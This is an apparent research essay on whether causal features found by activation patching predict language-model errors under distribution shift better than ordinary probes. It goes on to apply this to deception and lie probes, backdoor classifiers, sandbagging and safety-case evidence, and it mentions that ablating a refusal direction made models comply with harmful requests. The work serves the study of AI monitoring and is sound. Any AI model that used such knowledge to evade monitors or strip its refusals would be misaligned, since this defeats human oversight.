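Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, compared how well causal and non-causal features predict whether answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct are correct. They fitted each method on ordinary prompts for five tasks, then tested it after changing the prompts in two ways per task.

| Task | Changes to the prompt | Model's accuracy before | Accuracy after each change |
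|---|---|---|---|
| Find the name that appears only once | Chinese names; new wording | 98% | 83%; 71% |
| Say whether a price is within a range | New currency; typos | 96% | 91%; 80% |
| Name the country a city is in | New language; different examples | 90% | 86%; 78% |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | New option labels; a misleading extra option | 65% | 60%; 55% |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Longer passages; new wording | 97% | 96%; 92% |

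Huang and colleagues looked for causal features by starting from simple algorithms that earlier researchers had proposed and checked. In the names task, the model seems to determine whether the answer is the first or second name, then output the name in that position. The researchers used activation patching, which swaps activations between prompts, to find where the model stores the answer's position.

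For example, one prompt might be about Anna and Ben, with Ben deciding to give someone a book. The answer is Anna, the name mentioned first. In another prompt, about Carl and Dina, Carl gives the book, so the answer is Dina, the name mentioned second. The experimenter runs the first prompt but inserts activations from the second. If these activations carry the position of the answer, the model should output "Ben". If they carry the name itself, it should output "Dina", and if they carry nothing relevant, it should still output "Anna".

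The swap replaces only part of an activation:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of Q are perpendicular directions. The new activation matches the source prompt's activation along those directions and the base prompt's activation in all directions perpendicular to them. Distributed alignment search adjusts Q so that as many swaps as possible produce the answer the algorithm predicts. Huang and colleagues trained Q on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly.

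This test is more demanding than most steering experiments because researchers must predict a specific new answer for each swap. It also requires a good idea of how the model solves the task.

### Two ways to use a causal variable

Huang and colleagues introduced two methods that use these variables to predict correctness. Counterfactual simulation takes the causal variable from a new prompt and inserts it into k earlier prompts that the model answered correctly. The score is the share of these swaps that give the expected answer:

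score = (number of expected answers) / k

Suppose the answer to a new prompt is the first name, and the researchers insert the new prompt's position variable into ten old prompts. If the model gives the first name in nine of them, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model didn't properly compute the position in the new prompt. Using several old prompts averages out the effects of their other content.

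The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it requires k extra runs of the model and the value the variable should have. The researchers infer that value either from the new prompt, which amounts to knowing the right answer, or from the model's answer, which means waiting for it. Counterfactual simulation is therefore closer to checking an answer than to forecasting it.

Value probing is cheaper. A linear classifier learns to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", and its highest probability is the score:

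score = max(p_1, …, p_m)

The method predicts a correct answer if the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.98, and a likely mistake if the probability is 0.55. A model that had clearly computed the wrong position would still get a high score.

### Separating the feature from the method

Counterfactual simulation gave the best results on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The gain could have come from the feature or from how it was used, since the researchers changed both. With Chinese names, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 and an ordinary linear probe on the same causal variable scored 0.806, so much of the advantage there came from how the feature was used.

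The effect of the feature is clearer when comparing probes trained with the same method. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes to separate right answers from wrong ones at the causal variable, at the last token of the prompt, and on "background variables", the part of the activations at right angles to the causal variable. The table shows the probes' AUROCs, averaged over the two changes for each task.

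| Task | Causal variable | Last prompt token | Background variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.645 |
| Prices | 0.778 | 0.734 | 0.577 |
| Cities | 0.914 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| MMLU | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.714 |
| Harry Potter | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.658 |
| Average | 0.781 | 0.714 | 0.684 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the causal variable raised its average from 0.714 to 0.781. Almost two-thirds of this gain came from the names task. There was no gain on MMLU or Harry Potter because the causal variable in those tasks is already at the last token.

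The cities task gives some of the best evidence for the assurance claim. On ordinary prompts, the probe at the causal variable and the probe at the last token both had an AUROC of 0.895. After the prompts changed, the causal-variable probe's AUROC was 0.914 and the last-token probe's was 0.833. The swapping experiments had identified the more reliable location without any data from the new prompts. The prices task shows the same pattern with a smaller difference.

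Huang and colleagues also mapped many locations other than the last token, which might be an easy baseline to beat. A large number of these predicted correctness on ordinary prompts, but only a few still did on changed prompts, and those few were the locations that had causal effects.

The causal advantage also seems to grow with the size of the change. In one set of tests on the cities task, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and its confidence in its first few tokens predicted correctness slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (AUROC 0.903 against 0.893). With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score's AUROC fell to 0.693, while counterfactual simulation's rose to 0.918.

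One exception was the reworded names task, where the probe on background variables scored 0.749, compared with 0.665 for the probe on the causal variable. Value probing on the causal variable scored 0.805, so the variable still contained useful information. The ordinary probe had apparently learned a boundary between right and wrong answers that no longer fit the reworded task.

Some features in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it answers correctly. For example, a model has to read a price to judge whether it is within a range. Corrupting that information would ruin the model's answers, but if the model almost always reads the price correctly, the information can't be used to predict which answers will be wrong. A useful predictor has to affect the behavior and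 differ between the cases it is meant to separate. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing between equally causal features by their AUROC.

### From correctness to deception

The study is about correct answers, not deceptive ones. A wrong answer often means that a step in the computation failed, so checking whether that step took place makes sense. But a lying model may work out the truth before saying something else. To adapt counterfactual simulation to lies, researchers would need a tested account of how the model decides to mislead, comparable to the "first name or second name" algorithm.

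The Harry Potter task comes closest to deception because the correct response is to feign ignorance. Its causal variable represents refusal. But the model is instructed to conceal what it knows, and this is one of the two tasks where the causal variable gave the ordinary probe no advantage.

Huang and colleagues also deliberately chose changes that left the method of solving each task intact, the kind for which the invariance argument predicts success. A new kind of deception may depend on a different internal process, so a feature that caused the old kind might be irrelevant to it.

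Experiments on deception and backdoors only partly compare causal and non-causal features. Luikham compared kinds of training data instead, and Mahmoud and colleagues chose the features for their backdoor classifier before testing what those features caused.

The 100 components that Yoo and Skapars studied would suit a proper test. Researchers could ablate each component while the model role-plays, keep the ones that affect whether it lies, and fit a probe on those alone. They could then test that probe on insider trading and sandbagging against one built from components chosen by description or by accuracy on the role-play data.

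### Evidence from ordinary prediction problems

The best-known test of the invariance argument outside language models produced evidence against it. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models on some groups or settings and tested them on others. One task was to predict diabetes in people of a different race from those in the training data.

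Nastl and Hardt used existing research to help sort the features. For diabetes, they counted education and former smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. A broader "arguably causal" group included features such as obesity, which may be both a cause and an effect of diabetes.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate in the new setting than models that used only causes of the target, and their accuracy fell no more when the setting changed. In the five tasks that included effects of the target, adding those effects to the causal features always improved accuracy in the new setting. This fits the by-product objection well, since a symptom can help a doctor identify a disease without causing it.

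However, the causal models had much less information. To predict hospital deaths, they used 5 of 7,491 features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, they often did little more than predict the most common outcome. The comparison therefore tests the value of discarding every feature except known causes, which is more drastic than choosing between a causal feature and an equally informative by-product.

Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task, and hardly any beat the full set. The exceptions came from a task that involved predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. Those predictions improved when the model wasn't given the skill the question tested, even though that skill clearly affects the answer.

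They doubt that real datasets often meet the theory's conditions, though they don't consider the theory itself wrong. The theory's guarantee is also weaker than people tend to assume. If all the causes are available and the causal mechanism stays the same, the causal predictor has the smallest possible error under the most damaging change to the features. Under a mild change, another predictor may do better. In the example with a reassuring tone, the probe on the cause has by far the best worst-case result, but it comes last when the link is intact.

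Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that many of the features labeled causal in these datasets weren't stable. In the income prediction task, place of birth and race, which Nastl and Hardt had labeled causal, had some of the least stable relationships with the target. Many non-causal features were stable. Machlanski and colleagues suspect that some labels were wrong or that some influences weren't measured, either of which would violate the theory's conditions.

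They also ran a simulation in which they controlled how stable the non-causal features' relationship to the target was. The model with all features predicted better when that relationship stayed the same, and the causal model predicted better when it reversed. This explains the original results well, but the evidence of stability came from comparing the old and new settings, so someone with data from only the old setting couldn't have used it to choose the features.

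Even with perfect knowledge of the causal structure, keeping only a minimal set of features isn't necessarily best. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (2026) compares models trained on all features with models trained only on the target's Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting the target. Based on 3,450 synthetic tasks, it concludes that recovering the exact boundary is the wrong goal for prediction. Because a Markov boundary can include effects as well as causes, this result is more about the harm of discarding features than the value of causes.

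Researchers studying language models don't have to guess from published research which features are causes, because they can record any activation and rerun the model with it changed. Experiments like those of Huang and colleagues are therefore better evidence about probes than the results on diabetes or income. But restricting a probe to causal features can still discard useful information. Such a probe may miss more lies in situations that resemble its training data, in exchange for being somewhat more reliable in situations that don't.

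### How much evidence a use requires

That trade may be worthwhile for one use of a probe and not for another. Gupta and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for claims about misaligned behavior:

- Behavioral evidence shows how often a model does something in a given setting, according to a given method of evaluation.
- Functional evidence shows that the behavior reliably has an effect that matters for safety, such as misleading people, across realistic variations.
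- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behavior happens, through interventions and tests of other explanations.

Their example of causal evidence is a 2024 experiment on refusals. When the researchers removed a direction in the activations that seemed to control refusal, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but scored close to normal on general benchmarks.

Studies don't have to establish the levels in order. Researchers can establish a narrow causal mechanism without showing that it does any harm. For Gupta and colleagues, the right level depends on the intended claim or action. Behavioral evidence is enough for monitoring a model or disclosing a problem. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting or regulating a model, and causal evidence is for high-reliability safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use) that have to hold under changing conditions.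 The threshold also depends on how bad false alarms are compared with missed dangers.

Different claims about the same probe can need different levels of evidence. Ordinary testing can establish that it catches 90% of lies at a 1% false positive rate in certain scenarios, but a claim that it detects the model's intention to deceive needs causal evidence. Gupta and colleagues found false alarms on honest role-play, which show how easily such a claim can be wrong.

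A developer may also want to claim that the probe will keep working in untested situations. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that causal evidence makes this more likely but doesn't establish it. When they reworded the names task, the AUROC of the ordinary probe on the causal variable fell from 0.914 to 0.665. The swapping experiments alone would not have revealed this drop, so a safety case would also need tests in varied conditions.

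Some people object that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous when the potential harm is catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues agree that weak evidence can justify precautions, as long as nobody describes the evidence as settled. A developer could therefore use an unvalidated probe as one safeguard among several, without claiming to know what it detects.

### Representation and use

Part of the demand for causal evidence comes from philosophical work on what it takes for an internal state to represent something. Harding's (2023) *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria: the activations must contain information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

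A successful probe meets only the information criterion. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. For a yes-or-no property that is equally likely to be either, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an error of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the property.

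To test whether the system uses the information, Harding would remove it and see whether the system gets worse at its task. Because nobody knows how later layers decode the information, the intervention has to make every plausible successful probe less certain while leaving the rest of the activation alone. This is stricter than ablating the direction of one probe.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a model that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state can represent "verb" when the word is a noun, and the rest of the model uses that state. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives closely related conditions on information and use but doesn't require misrepresentation.

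In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling a state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. They use a test of earlier truth probes, trained on sentences without negations, to explain why accuracy isn't enough. On common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the sentences included negations. A probe might also have learned to detect claims that are easy to verify online or that most Westerners believe, because such claims coincide with the truth in most usable datasets.

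Harding, like Herrmann and Levinstein, cares whether a system uses its representations mainly because of what representations are supposed to explain. Harding wants to say that a system would have failed at its task if it hadn't represented a certain property, and a correlation can't support that claim. Herrmann and Levinstein require use because beliefs guide action. Because they also want to predict a model across many subjects, they add a different criterion, uniformity, which researchers can test without changing the activations. They found the failure on negations, for example, by trying new sentences.

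A monitor's forecast requires the correlation between a state and the behavior to persist, but it doesn't require a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A state can stay correlated with behavior without counting as a representation in Harding's sense.

Whether the model uses a feature can still matter for prediction when the model is mistaken. Suppose the model treats the noun "waltzes" as a verb and so wrongly rejects a sentence. A probe that correctly identifies the word as a noun would suggest that the model will accept the sentence, while a probe on the state that later layers act on would output "verb" and predict the error. The two probes agree whenever the model gets the word right, so a test set made up mostly of such cases would hardly distinguish them. But a probe on a by-product that copied the mistaken state would predict the error just as well, even if later layers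 didn't use that by-product.
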